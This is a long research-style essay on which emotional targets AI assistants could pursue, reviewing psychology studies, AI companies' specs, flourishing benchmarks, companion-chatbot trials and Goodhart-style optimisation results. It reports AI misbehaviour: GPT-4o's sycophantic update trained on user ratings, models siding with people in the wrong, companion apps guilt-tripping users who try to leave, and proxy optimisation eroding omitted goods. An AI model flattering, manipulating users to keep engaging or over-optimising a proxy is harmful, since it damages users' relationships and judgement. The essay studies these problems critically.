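| Sad and similar | 2.25 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| Fearful and similar | 2.20 | 1.51 | 0.31 |

On average, people want more of every kind of pleasant feeling and less of every kind of unpleasant feeling than they have. An AI that aimed at affect balance would therefore usually push in the direction they want, at least at first. But their ideal is to feel happy only a little more often than "most of the time", which is a rating of 4.

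The ideals for unpleasant feelings are harder to interpret. The lowest possible answer is 1, so anyone who wants even a little sadness raises the average. The average would be 1.46 if 65% of people wanted no sadness, 24% wanted a small amount and 11% wanted to be sad half the time. So the average doesn't show that the typical person wants any sadness.

How people feel is only weakly correlated with how they want to feel. For example, how happy people are accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how happy they want to be. An assistant that knew a man had been calm all week couldn't tell from that whether he was content or wished something would happen.

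Culture seems to affect what people want to feel more than what they do feel. Tsai and colleagues compared European Americans with people in East Asia, after adjusting for differences in how people use rating scales. European Americans wanted a surplus of pleasant over unpleasant feeling that was 0.48 standard deviations larger, but the surplus they felt was only 0.13 larger. They also wanted more excitement. The original theory predicted that they would want less calm, but they wanted slightly more, and their desire for calm grew over the two decades of data.

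These differences are too small for an assistant to infer what someone wants to feel from their nationality. If ideals in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, only about 68% of European Americans want a bigger surplus than the average East Asian does. Both groups also want far more pleasant feeling than unpleasant. Personal values matter too. In *Desired emotions across cultures*, Tamir and Schwartz found that people who valued self-direction wanted more interest and excitement, while those who valued tradition wanted more calm and less fear.

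Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested whether people would choose unlimited happiness if they could have it. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018), they asked 2,392 people in one study and 6,239 in another for their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, health and other goods. Participants typically chose about 70 to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. Even with a magic pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median person wanted to live only to 120. Ideals were lower in places such as China and Japan, where traditional philosophies stress that opposites depend on each other.

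Many more people chose the maximum for health than for happiness, so avoiding the ends of a scale may explain some of the result but can't explain all of it. Hornsey thinks people's idea of perfection includes some darker experiences. But someone who picks 75 out of 100 for happiness may want quiet afternoons when she feels nothing much, rather than misery. The result is better evidence against maximising happiness than for adding sadness.

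### Feeling what one wants to feel

Some people want to feel unpleasant emotions. A woman whose brother died in a factory fire may want to stay angry with the owners until the inquest is over. In *The secret to happiness* (2017), Maya Tamir and colleagues asked 2,324 people in eight countries which emotions they felt, which they wanted to feel, and how satisfied or depressed they were. Happier people more often felt the emotions they wanted, whether pleasant, like love, or unpleasant, like hatred. This was true even of people who wanted to feel worse than they did.

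The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the emotions people felt and wanted. If they hadn't, a mismatch between the two might have been only a sign of feeling bad, since most people who feel bad want to feel better. But Psychology in Action's *Is Happiness Feeling What's "Right"?* reports exceptions in China and Ghana, where a mismatch in love and trust didn't predict lower wellbeing. Because the researchers surveyed people only once, the cause could also run the other way. Someone whose life is going well may be more inclined to approve of whatever she feels.

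It also seems to matter whose wishes a person's feelings match. Yeung (2025), in *Emotion in Society*, compared people's emotions with the emotions they thought society expected of them, and found no general benefit when the two matched.

What people want to feel also depends on the occasion. *Should People Pursue Feelings That Feel Good or Feelings That Do Good?* (Tamir and Ford, 2012) found that people who generally wanted more happiness and less anger had greater wellbeing, but so did people who wanted anger only when it would be useful, as in a confrontation. An assistant that recorded "wants less anger" as a permanent setting would serve a tenant badly when she had to confront her landlord.

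Maximising the match between what people want to feel and what they do feel is still risky. If a lonely man wants to feel loved most of the time and rarely does, an assistant could improve the match either by helping him meet people or by persuading him to want less.

### What people would give up for happiness

People can want to be happy and still care more about other things. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options that differed in a few aspects of life. For example, one option might offer somewhat better health and the other much more free time. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each aspect mattered to people, and ranked 108 of them.

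| Aspect of life | Rank |
|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of you and your family | 1 |
| Health | 3 |
| Being a good person and living by your values | 4 |
| Having a meaningful life | 10 |
| Life satisfaction | 11 |
| How much of the time you feel happy | 31 |
| Avoiding sadness | 64 |
| Avoiding anxiety | 92 |

An AI that aimed at affect balance would work mainly on the last three. However, the top item includes the person's own wellbeing, which presumably includes some of her happiness. Benjamin and colleagues also warn that people may have found negative emotions harder to think about, because they had to consider having less of something bad.

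A follow-up, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), used more exact choices. People rated 126 aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between changes of a few points from those ratings. A mother who prefers 2 more points of her children's health to 8 more points of life satisfaction values a point of their health more than four times as much as a point of life satisfaction. Among the 896 people in the main analysis, a point of happiness or life satisfaction was worth about 1.6 to 2 times as much as a point of the average aspect. For parents, a point of their children's health was worth 67 times as much.

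Wanting to look like a good parent probably distorted the results without producing the whole pattern. The researchers asked which aspects people might exaggerate or play down to look good, and the responses explained 15% of the variation in the estimates.

British and American respondents in another study seemed to care much more about happiness. *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017), which surveyed about 6,500 people in each country, found that on average they preferred happiness to income, family, career success and education, but not to health. They also cared more about feeling good than about life satisfaction or doing worthwhile things, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking above. According to LSE Business Review's *Would you choose to be happy?*, one question asked people to choose between being satisfied with life but not having enough money to get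 by, and having enough money but not being satisfied. About three in five people chose health over happiness.

The two sets of results are compatible because Adler and colleagues asked about having or lacking happiness, while Benjamin and colleagues asked about having a little more of it. Someone might sacrifice her career to escape constant low mood, but give up nothing to become slightly more cheerful. Adler and colleagues also offered "having children" as an alternative, which is very different from the health of children one already has. The studies suggest that an assistant should try hard to improve a user's mood when it is bad and turn to other things once it is reasonably good.

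Dolan is inclined to think that people should care about things other than happiness only if those things make them happier, but a company that acted on this view would often overrule its users.

### Does wanting to be happy backfire?

If valuing happiness made people unhappy, an assistant that gave people what they wanted could harm them. In 2011, Iris Mauss and colleagues reported evidence that valuing happiness can have this effect. In their first study, 59 women rated statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me". Among those with little stress in their lives, women who valued happiness more had lower wellbeing and more symptoms of depression. In the second, 69 women read either an article praising happiness or a control article, and then watched a happy or a sad film. Those who had read the article praising happiness enjoyed the happy film less, apparently because they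 were disappointed with how they felt.

The experiment is better evidence of causation, but it split the women across four combinations of article and film, with only about 17 in each group. Other experiments have had mixed results. In one, by Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein, people who tried to feel happy while listening to Stravinsky ended up in a worse mood. Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon later found that trying did help when the music was cheerful. The association also varies between countries. In 2015, Brett Ford and colleagues found that motivation to pursue happiness went with lower wellbeing in the United States and higher wellbeing in Russia and East Asia, with no clear relationship in Germany.

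Part of the problem is the questionnaire. One of its statements is "I would like to be happier than I generally am", which unhappy people have an obvious reason to agree with. Another, "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me", expresses a worry rather than a value. In 2024, Felicia Zerwas, Ford, Oliver John and Mauss separated aspiring to happiness from being concerned about it, using several samples totaling 1,815 people. Aspiring to happiness was mostly harmless, but concern about one's happiness went with lower wellbeing, both at the time and later. In daily diaries, the people who worried felt bad about their own feelings even during pleasant events, as when someone spends her birthday dinner wondering why she isn't enjoying it more.

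This claim is much narrower than "pursuing happiness makes you unhappy", and more believable. It counts against constantly checking how happy you are, but not against having happiness as a goal. An app that asked the widow to rate her mood six times a day might teach her to worry about her ratings.

People may do better if they don't judge their bad feelings. In 2018, Ford, Phoebe Lam, John and Mauss published three studies of habitually accepting one's emotions. Among 1,003 people, those who did this more had better psychological health. In a laboratory study of 156 people, the more accepting felt less negative emotion during a stressful task. Another 222 people kept diaries, and the more accepting felt less bad on stressful days, which accounted for their better psychological health six months later. Accepting bad situations had no such benefit, so a man who dreads his job can accept the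 feeling and still look for another job.

These people were not randomly assigned to be accepting, and mild emotions are easier to accept than intense ones, so having milder emotions may have made them more accepting. Still, those who accepted their unpleasant feelings had fewer of them, which gives little support to emotional range as a target. An assistant that aimed to improve someone's balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings over a year would have good reason to encourage acceptance.

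Other people's expectations can make such worry worse. Egon Dejonckheere and colleagues asked 112 people with symptoms of depression to keep a diary for 30 days. Their symptoms tended to increase after they felt more social pressure not to be sad or anxious, but more symptoms didn't predict more pressure. In 2022, Dejonckheere's team surveyed 7,443 people in 40 countries. Those who felt more pressure to be happy had lower wellbeing, and the link was stronger in happier countries. The survey can't show whether pressure lowers wellbeing, though the diaries are some evidence that pressure comes first. An assistant that responded to every complaint by encouraging people to look on the bright side could add to this pressure.

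### When wishes are a poor guide

People choose partly by predicting how they will feel, and they often predict badly. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied Harvard students assigned to houses by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one, but a year later the two groups were about equally happy. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that many such errors arise partly because people predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general. This mismatch makes people look worse at predicting than they are, but it doesn't fully explain their errors. Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder found that Chicago commuters expected a journey to be less pleasant if they talked to a stranger, but those assigned to do so enjoyed it more. The widow might be wrong about the lunch in the same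 way.

People can also learn to want less because they have little. The economist Amartya Sen described a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had become used to deprivation, not because they were healthier. Someone who has never had friends may likewise tell an assistant she doesn't want any. She could be right, so the assistant shouldn't overrule her, but it could make sure she has had a real chance to find out whether she wants them.

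Finally, an AI can shape the wishes it is supposed to serve. Tsai and other colleagues found in 2007 that popular American storybooks showed more excited expressions than Taiwanese ones, and that preschoolers who heard an exciting story then preferred more exciting activities. An assistant that talks to someone every night for years has far more opportunity to influence her than a storybook. If it praises calm and she comes to want calm, her approval is weak evidence that the assistant was right to praise it.

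### Telling a passing wish from a considered one

An assistant needs to know both what people want at a particular moment and how they want to feel in general. The widow wants to keep talking at two in the morning, but on Sunday afternoon she says she wants to sleep more and depend on the assistant less. Tsai and colleagues analysed ratings of how people want to feel in general and deliberately left out what they want at a particular moment.

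The simplest method is to ask her at different times and in different moods. If she wants distraction only late at night, and says on several calm days that she would rather be asleep, the wish to sleep is probably the considered one. The questions should also mention what she would have to give up. Asking whether she would skip the lunch to avoid an hour of crying is more useful than asking whether she would like to feel less sad, which is too easy to say yes to. A few days later, the assistant could ask whether she was glad of her choice, though her memory of the day might be distorted.

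A randomised trial could also show whether the assistant changes what people want to feel. If users' ideals moved towards whatever was easiest for the assistant to provide, while the ideals of people without it stayed the same, the company should stop treating its users' ideals as independent evidence.

Considered wishes aren't always better. Social status ranked near the bottom in Benjamin and colleagues' first study, although other research suggests that people care about it a lot. The respondents may have been describing the people they would like to be. Calm people can also forget what distress is like. Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 women about pain relief in childbirth. They generally wanted to avoid anaesthesia a month before labour, wanted it during active labour, and preferred to avoid it again a month afterwards. During labour, they understood the pain in a way they couldn't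 fully at other times.

So the assistant shouldn't simply enforce what the widow said on Sunday. It could remind her at midnight that she had wanted to sleep, ask whether tonight is different, and accept her answer. If she gives the same answer every night for a month, it should raise the subject in the afternoon.

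## What do AI systems aim at now, and what have they done to users' feelings?

OpenAI now gives its models similar advice about people's passing wishes. On 29 October 2026 it published a new version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so when instructions don't cover a situation, they need to understand what people value.

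### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI organised the new Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of them is happiness or wellbeing. OpenAI uses "care" to mean attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, all of which can be done without considering whether those people are happy. Human agency is closer to a theory of wellbeing, because it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and autonomy is part of most accounts of eudaimonic wellbeing.

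OpenAI seems to have left wellbeing out deliberately. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, but not as one its models should pursue autonomously. This restriction is sensible because a model that decided for itself what was good for the widow might start arranging her life without asking her.

OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes what people want now from what they would want after thinking about it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI doesn't want GPT to aim for immediate approval or to decide privately what someone "really" wants. GPT should mention things the person may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, or that a choice that is harder now might fit their deeper commitments better. But GPT shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as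 a decision they have already made.

Under these rules, GPT could tell the widow that the memorial lunch will probably hurt and that she may still be glad she went. Then it would leave the choice to her. The examples allow for unpleasant feelings, but they don't suggest that such feelings can be good for anyone. In the email example, anger appears only as a possible cause of a mistake.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also objects that OpenAI removed passages about kindness and loving humanity and described the removal as retiring style guidance. The second objection seems right to the extent that warmth changes how a reply affects people. Hearing a hard truth from a cold assistant instead of a kind one would hurt the widow more than necessary.

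Anthropic has a comparable document for its model, Claude, called *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). According to the document, it is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. The aim is for people to return to Claude because it does them good, as they would to a trusted friend, and not out of compulsion. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find support elsewhere too.

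Anthropic also holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies that make people feel good, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. So if the hospital notes suggest the widow's husband was in pain, Claude can't comfort her by saying he wasn't. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) quotes Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, explaining that telling people something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them, provided it isn't harsh.

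The constitution opposes Claude suppressing or masking negative states, if it has any, but its passage on users' wellbeing has no similar remark about sadness or grief. Both companies let a model leave someone sad because they value honesty and people's own choices, not because they start from a view about which emotions belong in a good life.

AI models don't always behave as their companies describe. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. So companies also work on particular problems. Anthropic has concentrated on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

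OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and, in October 2025, changed ChatGPT's default model to better recognise distress and guide people towards real-world help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The figure measures how well replies met OpenAI's own standard, not whether users later felt better.

OpenAI also estimated at the time that about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. The same share of today's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1.8 million people.

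### Positive alignment

Laukkonen and colleagues think developers concentrate too much on preventing harm, which they call "negative alignment". They compare this to the work of twentieth-century psychologists, who learned a lot about mental illness but couldn't work out from it what a good life is. An AI could likewise avoid every known harm and still do little for anyone. They also criticize developers for dealing with harms one at a time, sometimes only after people have suffered them. An AI that aimed at flourishing might not flatter people in the first place, for example.

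The evidence for that last suggestion is mostly an analogy. Positive psychology, the study of strengths and wellbeing, has sometimes reduced psychiatric symptoms, so Laukkonen and colleagues expect positive alignment to reduce problems such as sycophancy. But training a model isn't much like having a patient practise gratitude. Researchers could test the idea by training one model to support flourishing and another only to avoid specific harms, then comparing how much each flatters people.

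By their definition, an AI is positively aligned if it remains safe and cooperative while supporting human and ecological flourishing in a "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored way". "Pluralistic" means it allows for different ideas of a good life. "Polycentric" means many institutions oversee it, so no single company decides what counts as flourishing. "User-authored" means its users choose the goals it helps them pursue.

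Laukkonen and colleagues don't choose between theories of wellbeing, because they think what makes a life good varies with culture, personal development and circumstances. They worry that a system with hidden values could push everybody towards the same few goals while its makers called this benevolent. They contrast this with guidance that people have agreed to. For example, the widow could authorise her assistant's midnight reminders, and someone else could choose an assistant that only follows instructions.

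A positively aligned assistant could therefore encourage the widow to go to the lunch and cry, if this served a goal she had chosen. It is less clear what the assistant should do for a man who has never chosen a goal. Many people never change the settings on their phones, so developers would have to pick a default for them. Laukkonen and colleagues also reject satisfying preferences regardless of whether they are appropriate, which means somebody has to judge which ones are. Users can choose much of the goal, but the developer still needs some view of wellbeing.

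### Benchmarks for flourishing

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring method. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, directed the research. The benchmark covers VanderWeele's six areas of flourishing and adds a seventh, faith and spirituality.

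It has 1,229 questions. Some have correct answers, including questions from professional licensing exams, while others ask for advice about a realistic situation. Other language models grade the advice, each playing an expert in one of the seven areas. They also grade it on any other area that seems relevant, so advice about a mortgage could lose marks for ignoring how the repayments would affect a marriage.

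The overall score is a geometric mean. If a model's scores in the seven areas are s₁ to s₇, then

Overall score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

Using a geometric mean penalises uneven scores. A model that gets 80 in six areas and 20 in happiness has an ordinary average of 71.4 but a geometric mean of 65.6, so it ranks below a model that gets 70 in everything. This penalty is useful if the first model got 20 because it was cruel, but it would be a mistake if the grader had marked the model down for giving people bad news they needed.

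Whether that happens depends on how the grader interprets happiness. The definition covers how happy people usually feel and how satisfied they are with life, so a careful grader could approve of advice that makes the widow cry on Sunday. Advice to go might also score well on relationships and meaning. A grader that mostly noticed cheerful wording would prefer the reply that kept her at home with something funny to watch. None of the seven areas rewards sadness itself, so a model that left someone sad would have to earn credit through honesty, relationships or some other benefit.

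Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, and the best scored 72 out of 100. The models were weakest on faith, character and meaning. These results are from July 2025, and companies have since replaced the leading models. The low scores for faith are also hard to interpret. If a user asks about debt, an answer that doesn't mention God might leave out part of her flourishing, or it might be the polite response. Laukkonen and colleagues would presumably let the user decide whether faith belongs in the answer.

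A benchmark like this also involves no users. The graders judge whether a reply would help someone, but nobody checks whether it did. Advice to call an old friend looks good to almost any grader, even if the friend wouldn't answer.

MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* reports that 80 experts from more than 40 institutions met in October 2025 to design tests of how AI affects people's reasoning, learning, and emotional and social lives. They identified 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity, and wrote scenarios with examples of appropriate and inappropriate replies.

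This approach could handle justified sadness better than a general happiness grade, because a scenario's writer can specify that a comforting falsehood is the wrong answer. Two of the project's questions are whether people can hold true beliefs and whether AI supports human connection or makes people dependent. The experts also planned to collect data from real use, which would help show whether the replies they consider appropriate do people any good.

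### When users' approval was the target

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) welcomed the company's later explanation of the failure and compared it to a good report on a technical outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

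OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its Model Spec already told the model not to be sycophantic, but this rule evidently had less effect than the reward.

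Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues have measured how common this behaviour is and how it affects people. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had agreed that the writers of the chosen posts were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers about half the time.

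They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

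A company that trained its model on these ratings would therefore make it worse at helping people get along. The participants had reason to like the answers, since they could judge how the conversation felt but not how the other person would have described the quarrel. The experiment compared two kinds of AI, with no group that talked to a friend or thought the matter over alone. It measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, and some may have apologised later.

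*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a newer, longer trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) assigned people to a more or a less sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic one ended up less satisfied with their in-person interactions and more likely to return to the chatbot. One plausible reason is that friends, who sometimes disagree or want to talk about their own day, seem like harder work after three weeks with a chatbot that readily agrees.

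This trial is among the best evidence that an AI can please people while making the rest of their lives less satisfying, because Ibrahim and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random. They also included a group that used no AI, but Ruan and colleagues note that the trial mainly reports comparisons between the sycophantic and neutral versions. It therefore provides more evidence about the harm of flattery than about whether a neutral chatbot is better than none. Being less satisfied with friends is also different from seeing them less, though one might lead to the other.

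### Do companion chatbots make people less lonely?

AI companions can make people feel less lonely, at least for a short time. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one for about 15 minutes reduced loneliness roughly as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, people who talked to a companion every day for a week tended to feel less lonely after each conversation, mainly, it seemed, because they felt heard.

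These studies include comparisons with activities that don't involve AI, which many others lack. But they measured loneliness only around the time of the conversation, so they don't show whether relying on AI for company reduces loneliness in the long run. The human comparison was also a 15-minute conversation with a stranger, which is a fairly low standard for company.

Over two weeks, texting with a stranger seems to reduce loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned about 300 first-year university students to text with a supportive chatbot, text with another randomly chosen student, or write a short journal entry each day. Those who texted another student became less lonely, while those who used the chatbot did about as well as those who kept a journal. The other student could become a friend, meet them for coffee or introduce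 them to someone else, which may explain why the benefit built up. The result may not apply to a housebound widow of eighty, who might have fewer such opportunities.

Cathy Mengying Fang, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a larger trial with OpenAI in 2025. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

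By the end, people were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less. People who used either of the two voices at first seemed less lonely and dependent than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among people who used ChatGPT a lot. People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. So an assistant would avoid personal topics if it aimed only to reduce loneliness, but might encourage them if it aimed to keep people independent.

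The most widely reported finding was that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups, because people chose how much to use ChatGPT. Someone whose flatmate has just moved out, for example, may chat more because they are lonely. The trial also had no group without AI, as Ruan and colleagues point out, so the small average changes might have happened anyway. Participants used ChatGPT for only a little over five minutes a day on average, much less than the widow does.

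Ruan and colleagues also argue that reported loneliness can miss part of the harm. A man who talks to an AI companion every evening may not feel lonely, but he may be getting out of practice at talking to people. The companion doesn't need favors from him and has no fears of its own to confide. He could feel fine for two years and notice the problem only when he tried to go on a date.

Hannah Rose Kirk, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues tested what happens when an AI tries to form a relationship with its users. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, then strengthened or weakened it to make the model behave more like a friend or more like a tool. In their trials, 3,532 people used different versions, some for a month. People enjoyed moderately relationship-seeking versions most and became most attached to them. They kept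 wanting to talk to the AI, but a month of frequent conversations did not detectably improve their psychosocial health.

This is a mild, real-life version of Parfit's addictive drug, which satisfies the desire it creates without making anyone's life better. A product team that measured enjoyment after each conversation, or how many people returned, would choose the moderately friendly version. The team would need to follow up weeks later to discover that users had gained nothing else from it. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared versions of AI with each other, so they could show that more friendliness didn't help, but their trials are less informative about the effects of giving up AI altogether.

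Some companion apps keep people talking without making them feel good, even in the moment. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 real farewells to popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the app responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these tactics led users to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. An app like this might even raise a user's emodiversity by adding guilt, curiosity and irritation to the emotions they feel.

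AI companions can also cause grief. Ruan and colleagues cite a New York Times article about a woman in love with a ChatGPT companion that lost its memory of her about once a week. Each time, she cried with her friends as if after a breakup. Her grief may have been fitting if she had lost something that mattered to her, but the product caused the loss every week, and a better memory would have spared her most of the grief. It is a hopeful sign that she still had friends to cry with.

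### Therapy and advice

The results are more encouraging when people start out unwell and the chatbot is designed to treat them. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot they trained on therapy dialogues written with experts. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. They measured everyone's symptoms after four weeks and again after eight.

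| Average fall in symptom score | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.13 | 2.63 | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety | 2.32 | 0.13 | 3.18 | 1.11 |
| Eating disorder concerns | 9.83 | 1.66 | 10.23 | 3.70 |

The rows use different scales, so we can compare groups within a row but not across rows. The depression scale runs from 0 to 27. At four weeks, Therabot users had improved 3.5 points more than people on the waiting list, which is a large effect by the usual standards. At eight weeks, the difference was 3.7 points.

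The waiting list also shows why a comparison group without AI matters. A company that looked only at its own users would have credited the chatbot with all 6.13 points of improvement, although people improved by 2.63 points without it. The remaining 3.5 points may still overstate the chatbot's effect, because people on a waiting list know they are missing out, and some may put off looking for other help while they wait for treatment. Comparing the chatbot with a self-help book or a human therapist would be a harder test. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a reply was unsafe, which would be expensive for a company with a million patients.

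In this trial, feeling better soon and feeling better later went together. That fits the earlier finding that people care most about improving their mood when it is bad. A man who can't get out of bed has good reason to want less sadness, and relieving it may help him see his friends and go back to work. Therabot also used methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, which often involves doing things patients would rather avoid. If its developers had trained it on how much people enjoyed each session, it might have stopped suggesting those things.

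Advice for people who aren't ill has had less effect. Lennart Luettgau, Summerfield and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain either to discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes or to chat with it about hobbies and interests. Two or three weeks later, 75% of those who got advice said they had followed it. The advice group's wellbeing was lower after the conversation than the hobby group's, but the difference was gone by the follow-up.

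Talking about a bad boss naturally feels worse than talking about gardening, so a model trained on how people felt straight after a conversation would learn to steer them towards gardening. The drop in mood didn't predict any lasting harm, and enjoying flattery doesn't predict a lasting benefit. The comparison group also talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than going for a walk. It also measured general wellbeing, which could miss a large benefit to someone who took good advice about a mole on her arm but felt no happier.

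### What the trials didn't measure

These trials mostly measured loneliness, symptoms, satisfaction or average mood. They weren't designed to test whether AI changes which emotions people feel, or whether people can still feel those emotions in response to events. So almost all the evidence on whether chatbots narrow or widen people's emotional range is indirect.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment may be the most relevant. A man who has been unkind to his brother would normally feel some guilt, which is one of the things that make people apologise. If a flattering AI convinces him that he was right, he will probably feel less guilty. His affect balance would improve, and the conversation would count as a success for an assistant with that target. Reduced guilt is a guess about why participants became less willing to make amends, because the experiment measured their beliefs and intentions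 but not their guilt. Researchers could easily check by asking participants how guilty they felt.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a flattering assistant, a candid one or none. Researchers would ask them periodically over several months how strongly they felt each emotion on a list and what had just happened to them. They could then compare people who had been through similar events. If users of the flattering assistant felt as much joy as everyone else but less guilt after being unkind, they would have lost some emotional capability even though their average mood would be higher. The trial would have to be large as well as long, because most people don't have a serious quarrel or lose someone they love in a given month.

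## What happens when an AI optimises each target hard?

A developer who tracked only average mood would count it as an improvement if flattery stopped a user from feeling guilty. Other measures of wellbeing can mislead in the same way once somebody tries to raise them. A hospital can learn a lot by asking patients how much pain they are in, but it would learn much less if it paid nurses according to the answers. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which Neth states in *Against Proxy Optimization* as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

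### Why it matters what a target leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimising an incomplete measure is harmful. In their model, a person cares about several goods, and more of any one is better for her if the others stay the same. The goods compete for limited resources, so beyond some point she can have more of one only by having less of another. Each good has a lowest possible level. The designer gives the AI a target that includes only some of these goods.

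Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles on a state that maximises its target, every good the target omits will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose the target includes the widow's mood but not her friendships, and she still sees a friend for an hour a week. The AI's only reason to keep these visits is that they may improve her mood, so if it can find any use of that hour that improves her mood more, it will replace them.

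Neth illustrates the problem with two goods, happiness and beauty, whose amounts x and y add up to the total value. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. People's total falls from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if they started with 2 of each.

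An incomplete target doesn't always leave people worse off than they were. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm can grow without limit under two conditions. Roughly, the first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and the second is that some omitted good can fall far enough. Neth objects that the first condition rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimisation could still do great harm if there were one. His simpler condition is that something the target omits is above its minimum now, and that losing it completely would make things worse than they are today, whatever else improved. That is plausible for the widow's friendships, at least for anyone who isn't a hedonist.

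These results describe where optimisation ends, but not how soon it gets there. A chatbot that only chooses its next reply may never come close to that endpoint. The assumption that more is always better also doesn't fit sadness. To include grief in the model, we would have to count something like how well the widow's sadness fits her loss, which is much harder to measure than how sad she is.

People who feel good usually say they are living well too. This doesn't help much because, as Neth points out, correlations like this can disappear when somebody starts optimising.

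### Where each target leads

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its designers never intended. An AI given the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles, and one given the goal of making them happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

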